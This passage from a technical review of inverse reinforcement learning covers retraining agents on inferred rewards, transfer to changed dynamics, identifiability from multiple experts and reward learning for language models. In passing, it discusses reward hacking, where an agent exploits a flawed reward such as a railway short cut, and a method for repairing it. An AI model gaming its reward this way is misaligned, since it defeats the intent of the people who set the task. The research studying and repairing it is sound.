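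Even with a dual method, there is reason to expect success but no guarantee. Sapora and colleagues class Abbeel and Ng's algorithm as dual, yet its guarantee covers a collection of policies, not the last set of reward weights. At the junction, an optimal agent always takes the high street if its reward is slightly higher and never does if it is slightly lower. No reward makes the expert's 80–20 split the only optimal policy, so matching it requires a mixture of policies.

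An entropy bonus removes this difficulty by giving each reward a single best policy. Ho and Ermon used this property to prove that a new policy trained on the inferred reward visits every state and takes every action exactly as often as the expert. The proof assumes that the IRL method can choose any reward function and has complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour, and that both IRL and the later reinforcement learning use the bonus and reach their exact optimum. It therefore supports retraining on a fully solved maximum-entropy reward, but not on a reward taken from the discriminator when a GAIL run stops. Ho and Ermon used the bonus in only one of their nine tasks.

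### Retraining simulated robots

Sapora and colleagues tested whether these worries matter in practice. They used simulated robots that learn to move by controlling their joints, including the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant and a Humanoid. The IRL method was a version of GAIL with improvements from later research, such as a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply between similar inputs. It received 100 trajectories from an expert policy, and the discriminator took only states as input, not actions.

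They then froze the final reward and trained new policies on it in the same environment. In Ant, the new policy's true return was negative. In Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the policies stopped improving well below the expert's level. The robots and their surroundings hadn't changed, so a difference between training and deployment conditions can't explain the failure.

Sapora and colleagues proposed three main repairs, and named the combination IRL++:

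- A policy buffer stores the trajectories of all past policies, so the discriminator continues to train on early mistakes that the current policy no longer makes.
- An ensemble averages the rewards of five discriminators. Each learns from a different policy, so together they cover more states, and a mistake by one has less influence.
- Random resets occasionally replace the policy with a new one. The resets are most likely early in training and become rarer, so the method starts out more like a dual method and becomes more like a primal one.

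Retraining on the repaired rewards worked significantly better, although it was still slow in Walker and Ant. To find out which repairs mattered, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the inferred and true rewards in Ant, on states that the learner visited. These are the results with five policies in training:

| Version | Correlation with the true reward |
|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.14 |
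| Standard IRL plus buffer | 0.43 |
| Standard IRL plus resets | 0.63 |
| Full method without resets | 0.25 |
| Full method without buffer | 0.57 |
| Full method | 0.67 |

Resets account for most of the improvement. The distinction between primal and dual methods would lead us to expect this, since after every reset the current reward has to train a policy from scratch. Using several policies also helped, as the full method's correlation was only 0.41 with one. A larger reward network made the correlation worse, so a lack of capacity wasn't the problem.

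Correlation is an imperfect substitute for retraining. In the four-plan example, the correlation was 0.98, but training still led to the railway line. Potential-based shaping can also lower the correlation without changing the best policy. The ablation is good evidence about how the repairs work, but the evidence that they help comes from the retrained policies.

### Evolving a potential for beginners

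A repaired reward may still be hard to learn from. Shaping changes the expert's and the learner's returns by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same and the game doesn't favor well-shaped rewards. Sapora and colleagues therefore added a second stage that searches for a potential function Φ with the reward already fixed.

The optimal value function would be the natural choice because it makes one-step scores reliable, but an estimate of it learned by training an expert is probably accurate only in states the expert visits. Beginners, who need the most help, spend their time in other states.

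Sapora and colleagues instead used evolution strategies, which improve a set of numbers by trying random variations and moving towards the ones that work best. They tried 64 variations of the potential in each of 300 generations. For each variation, they trained a new policy on the shaped reward and measured the area under its learning curve, which is larger when the policy improves quickly. This took 19,200 training runs, though many covered only the first part of training. They call the combination of IRL++ and the evolved potential EvIL.

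This search makes sense only with a fast simulator, where an engineer can do the long search before training in the real world. On a physical robot, the search would take more time than it saved in one later training run.

EvIL matched or exceeded the expert in Hopper and Humanoid, and in Ant it scored thousands of points above the standard method. Shaping with the expert's value estimate helped in Ant but slowed training in the other three environments. The evolved potential could not have changed which policies were optimal, so it must have helped by making learning easier. A new agent can therefore fail at retraining because the reward's best policy is bad or because the agent never found that policy. Training for longer or adding a potential may fix the second problem but not the first.

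Two further tests changed the environment after the reward was complete. In one, the simulator replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. In the other, it altered the robots' limb lengths and joint ranges, with ten variations of each robot. Policies trained on EvIL's reward in the altered environments did better than those trained on the unshaped IRL++ reward, and both did better than behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions by supervised learning. The cloned policies did especially badly when the limbs changed.

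The comparison with cloning favours EvIL because its agents could practise in the new environment and the cloned policies couldn't, but a reward is supposed to offer that advantage. The comparison with IRL++ is more informative about shaping, since both methods allowed practice. It shows that a potential evolved for one body can still help an agent learn to control a somewhat different one.

### Better co-trained policies and worse retrained ones

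McKinney and colleagues studied rewards learned from preferences rather than demonstrations. Their method repeatedly collects short pieces of behaviour from a policy, compares pairs of them, fits a reward to the comparisons, and trains the policy further on that reward. A program compared the pairs using the true reward, with occasional errors. Because the true reward was known, they could measure exactly how well each policy performed.

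One experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, varied how long the co-trained policy practised while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with the number of comparisons fixed at 2,000. For each amount of practice, ten rewards were learned and five new policies were trained on each. With more practice, the co-trained policies improved, but the new policies did worse.

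An engineer who looked only at the co-trained policy would therefore have chosen the setting that produced the worst reward for training another. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the comparison data. With 8 million steps, the policy was soon good, so most comparisons were between two clips of fast running, whereas with 1 million they covered behaviour from poor to good. A reward fitted mostly to fast running may distinguish good running from excellent running but give little guidance to an agent that can hardly stand.

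This explanation is plausible but unproven, because McKinney and colleagues did not change the mix of comparisons while holding everything else fixed. In a grid world of 100 squares, retraining worked, and extra training did not noticeably harm the retrained policies. This was true even though the inferred reward moved further from the true reward after 400,000 steps, by a measure that ignores shaping and scale.

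A larger grid world shows more clearly how a learned reward can fail. A wall with a narrow gap divides its 400 squares into an inside room and an outside room, and the agent earns true reward for staying inside. The co-trained policy usually stayed inside, so the preference data contained little about the outside, and the neural network trained on that data sometimes assigned very high rewards to squares there. Some policies retrained on the reward from a single network did much better than the co-trained one, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

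The grid was small enough for McKinney and colleagues to calculate the best new policy for each inferred reward, allowing for a little randomness, instead of training one by trial and error. The failures therefore occurred because the inferred rewards favoured the wrong behaviour, not because of poor exploration, which might explain the robots' failures.

Averaging the rewards of five networks removed the problem. Every retrained policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart, and the co-trained policies hardly changed. If the networks' errors on unfamiliar squares were independent, averaging five of them would reduce the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The largest error among 200 such squares would then fall from about 2.7 standard deviations of a single network's error to about 1.2. A reduction of this size is often enough to bring a false peak below the true reward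 inside the room.

Real ensembles do less well than this calculation suggests if their members share errors, and members trained on the same comparisons probably do. McKinney and colleagues also warn that repairs that work in small experiments may not work in large ones. Still, the ensemble made a large difference to new agents that was barely visible in the co-trained policy, which shows the weakness of judging a reward by that policy.

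### Rewards that did train new agents

Some rewards learned alongside one policy can train another. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) also uses a discriminator to compare a policy with an expert, but its reward comes from a separate network. The method uses the discriminator's output to calculate how to change that network's parameters so that a policy trained on the reward would visit each state about as often as the expert does.

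GAIL uses only the latest correction as its reward, whereas f-IRL's reward accumulates all the corrections so far. Suppose the rewards for the high street and the ring road both start at zero, so an agent with an entropy bonus chooses each half the time. The corrections gradually raise the high street's reward until it is about 1.39 higher and the agent chooses it 80 per cent of the time, as the expert does. The discriminator then gives the same output for both roads and the corrections stop, but the difference of 1.39 remains in f-IRL's reward.

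Ni and colleagues gave each method one expert trajectory per robot, then trained new policies from scratch on the final learned rewards. The table shows the true return of each policy as a fraction of the expert's. The f-IRL figures are averages over three versions of the method.

| Robot | f-IRL, co-trained | f-IRL, retrained | Maximum-entropy IRL, co-trained | Maximum-entropy IRL, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
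| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Walker | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

The retrained policies did about as well as the co-trained ones, and clearly better in Ant. Learning from a fixed reward may be easier than learning from one that keeps changing. Together with the failures in *EvIL*, these results suggest that co-training itself is less of a problem than keeping a reward that was meant only to correct the current policy. The two studies used different software and learning algorithms, so this is not a controlled comparison. But both used rewards that depend only on the state, so that feature alone can't explain why retraining worked in one and failed in the other.

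The same experiments are weaker evidence against AIRL. In HalfCheetah, AIRL's co-trained policy scored only 0.19, and a policy retrained on its reward scored −0.03. AIRL's co-trained policies scored almost nothing on the other robots, so Ni and colleagues didn't test retraining there. Fu and colleagues had found AIRL about as good as GAIL at imitation, but Ni and colleagues' version failed before retraining began, so its result can't show how a good AIRL reward would perform.

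Retraining also mostly worked in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025). The method starts with a reward written by a person and learns a correction from preferences. In each round, it trains a policy on the current reward and compares the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy. If the reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction is biased toward lowering the worse trajectory's score rather than raising the better one's. In the railway example, the agent would discover the short cut, and the method would learn that people prefer the ordinary route and reduce the short cut's score.

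New policies trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in all three simulations tested: controlling a fleet of vehicles on a motorway, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. With further training, performance stayed the same in the traffic task and improved in the pandemic task. In the insulin task, performance eventually deteriorated when training went on for much longer than it had during the reward repair.

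The insulin result means that passing the retraining test once is not enough, because the outcome depends on how long the new agent trains. An agent that trains longer can find behaviour that earlier agents never reached and that nobody has compared with anything better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible advice for using the reward, but success under that condition doesn't show that the reward can train a more capable agent later, which is one reason for wanting a reward.

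Training on an inferred reward has also worked for language models. In *IR³* (2026), a policy trained on a reward inferred from an expert model's outputs reached a true reward of 4.41, compared with 2.15 for the starting model and 4.55 for the expert. A method that trained the policy directly from the same comparison, without an explicit reward, did slightly better, at 4.52. The inferred reward was therefore good enough for training, although it wasn't needed just to copy the expert.

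### Retraining without a known true reward

Simulated robots come with a true reward for judging a new policy, but human behaviour does not. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) tested rewards inferred from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells, froze each reward, trained new agents on it from scratch, and counted how often the agents reached their destinations on unfamiliar voyages.

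An agent trained on a neural-network reward from a version of AIRL arrived 59.1 per cent of the time. Fu and colleagues built the policy's probabilities into the discriminator, but this version did not, and it used the discriminator's output directly as the reward. In theory, such a reward becomes flat when the co-trained policy matches the ships' behaviour. This one was still useful for retraining, which suggests that the policy had not matched it.

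The AIRL reward did much worse when it was used to generate complete routes. Its routes, and those from a related reward that adapted to individual ships, were 12 to 14 times as long as the real ones. A simple weighted sum of features produced the most realistic routes, at 0.77 times the real length, but was the worst of the rewards for training new agents on the same sea. Reaching the destination is also a lenient standard, because it ignores how safely or directly the ship got there.

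*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by learning the reward without training a policy alongside it. The method first fits a diffusion policy to the demonstrations. This policy generates an action by starting with random noise and refining it, so it learns in which direction to change an action to make it more like the expert's. Under the maximum-entropy model, the action's value Q increases fastest in that same direction. The method recovers Q from these directions, then the state value V, and finally the reward, which is Q minus the discounted average value of the next state.

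Each network trains once, and the reward does not have to correct a changing policy. In most of the tests, training was two to three times as fast as with the fastest existing methods, and the rewards were as good or better.

The directions show how actions compare within a state, but not how valuable one state is compared with another. Chen and colleagues add a stage that infers a value for each state, but Cao and colleagues proved that the expert's policy is consistent with any choice of these values. Also, adding noise to the expert's actions shows which actions would be worse only in the states the expert visited.

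## When an inferred reward carries over to changed dynamics

Most of the retraining tests described so far train the new agent in the expert's world. But the main argument for inferring a reward, rather than copying a policy, is that the reward can still be used if the world changes after the demonstrations. A reward can pass the retraining test in the old world and fail it in the new one, even when the agent has only one decision to make.

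### Swapping the exits

A car reaches a junction where a left turn leads to a goal worth 10 and a right turn leads to a pit worth 0. The best achievable value at the junction is 10, so the optimal advantages are 10 − 10 = 0 for left and 0 − 10 = −10 for right. A new agent trained with these two numbers as its reward will learn to turn left.

Now suppose roadworks swap the two exits, so that a left turn leads to the pit.

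| Roads | Reward used | Left | Right | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Advantage | 0 | −10 | Left, to the goal |
| Swapped | Advantage from the original roads | 0 | −10 | Left, into the pit |
| Swapped | 10 for reaching the goal | 0 | 10 | Right, to the goal |

The advantage also misranks plans on the swapped roads. It gives 0 to the plan that ends in the pit and −10 to the plan that ends at the goal, so a ranking planner would choose the pit even from a complete list of plans.

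An advantage is the true reward plus potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the optimal policies. Shaping remains harmless on any roads if the engineer calculates it from the state the car actually enters. On the swapped roads, the shaped reward would then be 0 for entering the goal and −10 for entering the pit. The failure comes from storing the result under the action, because the number for "left" then includes the value of the place where a left turn used to lead. Fu and colleagues point out that such a reward generally stops being a shaped version of the true reward once the dynamics change. The formula that Cao and colleagues derived for the entropy-regularised driver has the same weakness, since it averages the next state's value over the old transition probabilities.

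### When an advantage can pass for a reward

An engineer trying to learn a reward can learn an advantage by accident. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies rewards fitted to people's comparisons of short clips. Like Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues question the standard assumption that people only add up the rewards in each clip. Suppose each minute of driving has a reward of −1, and one driver spends two minutes going towards the station while another spends two minutes going away from it. Both clips total −2, yet most people would prefer the first. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The first driver's regret is 0, and the second's is 4, because the second driver spends two minutes going away and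 needs two more to come back.

The regret of a single step is the negative of its advantage. So if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they add up rewards, the function it learns approximates the optimal advantage.

In an unchanged world, the exact optimal advantage works very well as a reward. The best action in every state gets 0 and all others get less, so an agent that takes the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal, whatever the discount factor. The agent also can't gain by staying in a promising position, as the agent in the three-state world did. Across 100 small tasks, Knox and colleagues found that agents learned faster from a fitted advantage than from the true reward. Training isn't necessary, though, since choosing the action with the highest advantage gives the same policy.

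However, a fitted advantage can be off by a constant at every step, and this error can be serious. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change the comparison between two clips of equal length, so the data don't determine the constant. Suppose the fitted scores are all 1 too low. Ten correct turns to the station then score −10 in total, while a wrong exit at the first junction, with a true advantage of −5, scores −6 and ends the trip, so the agent will take the wrong exit. If the scores are too high, the agent may circle forever to avoid finishing.

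Knox and colleagues predicted that the total score of the best-scoring loop would determine which error the agent makes. The agent would circle endlessly if the total was positive and finish the task if it was negative. They used this rule to predict when training on the fitted function would do better or worse than choosing its highest-scoring action. The two approaches performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Including clips that continue after the end of the task, with a reward of 0 for each further step, moved the highest score in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

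In the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox advises against using the learned advantage as a reward, but considers the results less bad than expected if the engineer deals with this problem. That assessment applies to unchanged dynamics, but on the swapped roads even a perfectly learned advantage fails.

Knox and colleagues also suggest that the reward models behind ChatGPT and similar systems may have learned advantages rather than rewards. Developers fine-tune these systems as if each reply were a separate decision, ignoring later turns of the conversation. This makes sense if the reward model has learned an advantage, but is hard to justify if it has learned a reward. Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation to changed dynamics as one reason to learn a reward function instead.

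### Attaching the reward to states

Fu and colleagues' solution was to give AIRL separate networks for the reward and the shaping. They wrote the learned part of the discriminator as

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The network g takes only the current state as input, so it can't store where an action leads. The network h represents the potential. AIRL trains both together, and the engineer then keeps g as the reward and discards h.

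In the junction example with γ = 1, a perfect fit could set g to 10 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and h to 10 at the junction and the goal and 0 in the pit. On the original roads, f is then 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 for a left turn and 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 for a right turn. These are the advantages that explain the driver's choice, while g contains only the reward of 10 at the goal, which is still correct after the swap.

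Fu and colleagues proved that a state-only reward obtained in this way trains an optimal policy under any dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state, the inferred reward reproduces the optimal policy in the original world, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. They also proved that a reward must be state-only to be robust to every change in the dynamics.

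Suppose the car in the junction world returns to the junction after each visit to an exit, so it always alternates between the junction and an exit. Without discounting, adding 20 to both exits and subtracting 20 from the junction leaves the total for every round trip unchanged, so demonstrations can't reveal the error. But if new roads let the car stay in the pit but not at the goal, the altered reward gives it 20 per step for staying in the pit and an average of 5 per step for going back and forth to the goal. A new agent trained on this reward will learn to stay in the pit. If the original car had been able to wait in any state, the states would have been linked and the demonstrations could have ruled out this reward.

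The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In random worlds with 16 states, AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a new policy trained on that reward was optimal under different dynamics. When the reward could also depend on the action, the new policy was only slightly better than random.

In a second test, Fu and colleagues moved a wall in a small maze, and the agent had to reach a goal. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached it consistently. Rewards that depended on the action encouraged agents to follow the expert's old path, which the wall now blocked. A policy trained by GAIL and transferred unchanged scored −29.9, where higher is better. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a score of −8.87 for state-only AIRL in a later run of the same task.

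In the third test, Fu and colleagues inferred a reward from the normal running of the four-legged Ant, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on that reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs, a gait that did not appear in the demonstrations. It scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for the transferred GAIL policy and 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. The inferred reward clearly captured more than the expert's movements, but the new policy was far from optimal, scoring about 41 per cent as much as the one trained on the true reward.

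*Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a learned weight for each state, which raised the Ant's score from 111.71 to 298.09 in the paper's own comparison. In the maze, the best method was a weighted version of GAIL, which doesn't separate reward from shaping, so good transfer there doesn't specifically support Fu and colleagues' explanation.

Restricting the reward to states can also reduce performance in the original world. When imitating the HalfCheetah expert, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on the action, but only 891.9 with a state-only reward. A state-only reward can't represent a preference about actions, such as a driver's dislike of sharp steering. The restriction is sometimes acceptable, since the EvIL rewards that trained robots with altered limbs depended only on the state too.

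### Gaps in the AIRL proof

Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what conditions the expert's actions must meet. For example, in a world with only one action, chance could take a car from any state to any other. All states would be linked, but watching the driver would reveal nothing about the reward because the driver has no choices.

The gap matters when outcomes are random, because the demonstrations then show only that different actions lead to the same average potential, which doesn't prove that every possible next state has the same potential. Cao and colleagues repaired the result by requiring either deterministic dynamics or, in each state, at least as many actions with independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. Under this requirement, linked states are necessary and sufficient for identifying a state-only reward up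 to a constant.

They also showed how to check whether a state-only reward can explain the expert. With 100 junctions and three turns at each, comparing each of two turns with the third gives 200 equations for 100 unknown state values. For most policies, no set of values satisfies all of them, so an engineer can discover before training anything that the assumption is false.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) report in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that AIRL transferred poorly in later research, where critics blamed its idealised conditions or its proof. Zhang and colleagues instead blame the reinforcement-learning algorithms. They claim that the reward transfers if the matrix P − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P is the table of transition probabilities under the optimal policy, I is the identity matrix, and rank is the number of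 linearly independent rows. They show that large, randomly generated tables almost always meet this condition.

The one-action world seems to be a counterexample to this argument. If every state can lead to every other, P − I has the required rank, but with only one action available, the demonstrations contain no information about the reward. Zhang and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on that theorem. They recommend inferring the reward with an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's experience, then training the new agent with one that also reuses older experience. They report that this combination improved transfer significantly, so some of AIRL's failures may come from the training algorithm.

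### What a second environment reveals

An engineer who doesn't want to assume a state-only reward can observe experts in several environments. Suppose another driver with the same preferences uses the swapped roads and turns right. The advantage inferred from the original roads predicts a left turn, so the engineer can reject it. A reward of 10 for reaching the goal explains both drivers.

The same idea works in larger problems. Cao and colleagues' formula expresses the reward in terms of an expert's policy and an unknown value function v. Two experts with the same reward must give the same answer for every state and action:

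λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

The subscripts distinguish the two experts, whose dynamics or discount factors differ. With 100 junctions and three possible turns at each, there are 300 equations for 200 unknown values. Even perfect data leave one unknown undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither expert's choices.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the experts' behavior determines the reward up to this constant exactly when the system of equations has rank 199, or 2|S| − 1 for |S| states. The condition is equivalent to an earlier one by Cao and colleagues but much easier to check. It depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so an engineer can check it before collecting any demonstrations.

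If the two experts act under the same dynamics and differ only in their discount factors, the reward can be recovered up to a constant only when the actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. In the paper's grid of 100 squares, two experts with different discount factors were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as were two experts whose moves were subject to different amounts of randomness.

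If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions, as the weather does for a driver, no number of experts is enough to fully identify the reward. An inferred reward could wrongly include a bonus of 100 for every rainy minute, and no driver's choices would reveal the mistake because no driver can affect the rain. But for the same reason, the mistake wouldn't affect a new agent that can't control the weather.

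Training an agent doesn't require fully identifying the reward. The paper proves that every reward compatible with the observed experts will train an optimal agent in a new environment if and only if observing another expert there would not narrow the set of possible rewards. In a windy grid world with 400 states, demonstrations from four experts who faced different wind patterns didn't identify the reward, but the recovered reward trained an optimal policy under wind patterns that none of them had faced.

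A model of a company's investment decisions gave a similar result. The company controls its capital, while its productivity fluctuates independently. Two experts gave a system of rank 552, short of the 799 needed for identification. Yet the condition for transfer held in a third environment where the productivity shocks were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the first two. When the reward was restricted to a weighted sum of three known accounting features, the same two experts were enough to identify it exactly.

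### How different the environments must be

These results assume that the engineer knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that two environments can meet the rank condition and still be nearly useless when data is limited.

Their example has a good state with a reward of 1, a bad state with a reward of 0, and two possible actions. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the expert does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But if β is tiny, the experts' actions barely affect the next state, so the experts choose almost at random. A reward with the opposite sign, −1 in the good state and 0 in the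 bad one, then explains both experts' behavior almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent trained on the reversed reward will usually leave it.

We can picture the rewards that fit one expert as a line through the true reward. Each point on the line is the true reward plus some shaping that doesn't change the expert's behavior under its dynamics. A second expert gives another line, and if the lines aren't parallel, they cross only at the true reward. Limited data turn each line into a band. When two bands cross at a small angle, they overlap in a long, thin region that contains rewards far from the true one. If each band extends a distance w on either side of its line, the largest possible error is w / sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the lines.

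| Angle between environments | Largest reward error, with w = 1 | Error squared |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10° | 11.5 | 132 |
| 1° | 115 | About 13,100 |

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's upper bound on the new agent's regret grows with the squared error. The two researchers use principal angles, which extend the angle between two lines to larger spaces, because real problems have many dimensions. The smallest principal angle is always zero because no environment can reveal a constant added to the reward. The second-smallest determines how well a reward inferred from both experts transfers to arbitrary dynamics.

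They also prove that a reward inferred from a single expert transfers approximately to a new environment if the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. So demonstrations should come from environments that differ substantially from each other. If only one environment is available for demonstrations, the new agent's environment should be close to it.

The guarantees are too loose for an engineer to use in deciding how many demonstrations to collect. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound on regret contains the factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest possible reward, τ is the strength of the bonus, and H = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and R = τ, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their conditions are sufficient in the worst case and may not be necessary.

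Their experiments support the qualitative prediction. Two experts moved around a grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. The researchers varied the strength of the wind and used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. They then trained agents in a south wind, and in a grid where each command moved the agent in another command's original direction, a larger version of the swapped exits. As stronger winds made the experts' environments more different, the inferred reward transferred better to both new environments.

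### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A robotics laboratory can change an object's weight or friction more easily than it can get another demonstration from a skilled operator. In cases like this, an engineer can choose the most informative environments for the demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making this choice from a fixed set of available dynamics.

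In the method's warm-up phase, the expert demonstrates the task in each environment in turn until the first reward estimate is reasonably reliable. In the active phase, the algorithm uses the current estimate to calculate how informative another demonstration in each environment would be. A demonstration is informative if a small change in an uncertain part of the reward would noticeably change the expert's behaviour in that environment. The expert then demonstrates the task in the most informative environment, and the algorithm updates the reward estimate and repeats the calculation.

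Villin and colleagues proved that after the warm-up, the upper limit on the worst regret across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the demonstrations can reveal, but not on the number of environments, which affects only the length of the warm-up. For an environment outside the set, the guarantee includes an additional error that more demonstrations can't remove. This error comes from parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect the expert's behaviour in any of the available ones.

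The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert maximises return plus an entropy bonus of known strength. If the engineer has the wrong model of the expert, the guarantee gains an error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The warm-up may use at most half the demonstrations, but its required length depends on the unknown reward. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up.

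The experiments used sets of 100 random mazes with 49 squares each, where the expert preferred some goals to others. A version that skipped the warm-up and chose mazes actively from the start needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 spread evenly across the mazes, but the theorem doesn't cover this version. The two-phase version caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations.

The algorithm often chose unsolvable mazes. When every goal was blocked but there was plenty of open space, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares. A successful demonstration in an easy maze could have left it uncertain whether the expert had such a preference.

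Villin and colleagues also generated sets of ten environments with 20 states each, collected 100 demonstrations, and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. In one kind of set, the environments all differed from each other by similar amounts. In the other, the differences were uneven, so some environments were nearly redundant. The table shows the largest regret in any new environment, multiplied by 100.

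| How the demonstrations were used | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up followed by active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Actively choosing environments helped most when some environments were more alike than others, because taking them in turn wasted demonstrations on the redundant ones. When the environments differed from one another about equally, using several mattered much more than choosing among them.

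With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Ng and Russell's argument for inferring rewards, and of what Sapora and colleagues found with altered robots. The likely reason is that Villin and colleagues let the reward depend on both the state and the action, so it could contain the kind of shaping that sends the car into the pit when the exits are swapped.

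## Language models: one inferred reward for reranking and for training

When a language model answers a question, the next state is always the text so far plus the words the model adds. These dynamics are the same for every model, so a failure in training can't come from a change in dynamics like the swapped exits. This makes text a good setting for comparing the two uses of an inferred reward, reranking and training.

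### Text as a decision process

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way of applying IRL to text. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the dynamics append that token to the state. The policy is the language model, which gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Other methods use larger actions, such as a whole step of an argument or the complete answer.

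The dynamics can still change if the model talks to a user or operates software, because they then include the replies of that user or software. Even without such replies, a new model's early answers may be unlike anything the reward has scored. Restricting the reward to states kept AIRL's rewards usable when the roads changed, but it would help little here. The state is the text so far, which includes the latest token, so a state-only reward can still depend on the latest action.

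Classical maximum-entropy IRL has to compare the expert's text with everything else the expert could have written. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens. Wu and colleagues therefore train a policy alongside the reward and use its answers as a sample of the possible ones. An answer with return R that the policy writes with probability π gets the weight exp(R)/π, which corrects for the policy writing some answers too often and others too rarely. This makes the calculation feasible, but it means the reward is again trained together with a policy.

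Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to learn from expert text. Like behavioural cloning, it trains a model to reproduce the expert's output, one token at a time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) presents IRL as the same fitting problem with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal for some reward, and argues that this constraint makes IRL generalise better. But Cao and colleagues' formula implies that every policy that gives each token some probability is entropy-regularised optimal for some reward, so the constraint rules out none of these policies unless the engineer also restricts the reward. Any advantage over fine-tuning must come from that restriction or from training the model on answers it generates itself.

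### How R-AIRL scores reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one reward that could train a model, rerank its answers and locate its mistakes. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts the discriminator game to worked solutions. The critic, a language model with a new final layer, estimates at each token the probability D that the solution is good. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which is zero when D is 0.5 and positive when D is higher.

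A critic trained only to distinguish the expert's solutions from the policy's could learn the expert's writing style instead of good reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues therefore label a policy's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's. The bad examples are the policy's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign changed to a minus.

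The reward has three forms. The sparse form scores only the last token, the interval form scores every fifteenth token, and the dense form scores every token. The sparse and interval forms copy each score to the unscored tokens before it. In training, R-AIRL averages the rewards over a solution, compares this average with those of other solutions to the same question, and applies the result equally to every token. The policy therefore gets no separate credit for individual steps, even with the dense form.

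Fanconi and colleagues tested three open-weight models, each with between 4 and 8 billion parameters, on school arithmetic (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The best form of R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in 7 of the 9 combinations of model and question set. The sparse form alone also won in 7, so that count does not depend on picking the best of three forms. The interval form won in 6 and the dense form in 4. The sparse form gained about 14 to 16 percentage points on GSM8K, but its four other wins were all by less than 2 points, too little to be sure of any one of them.

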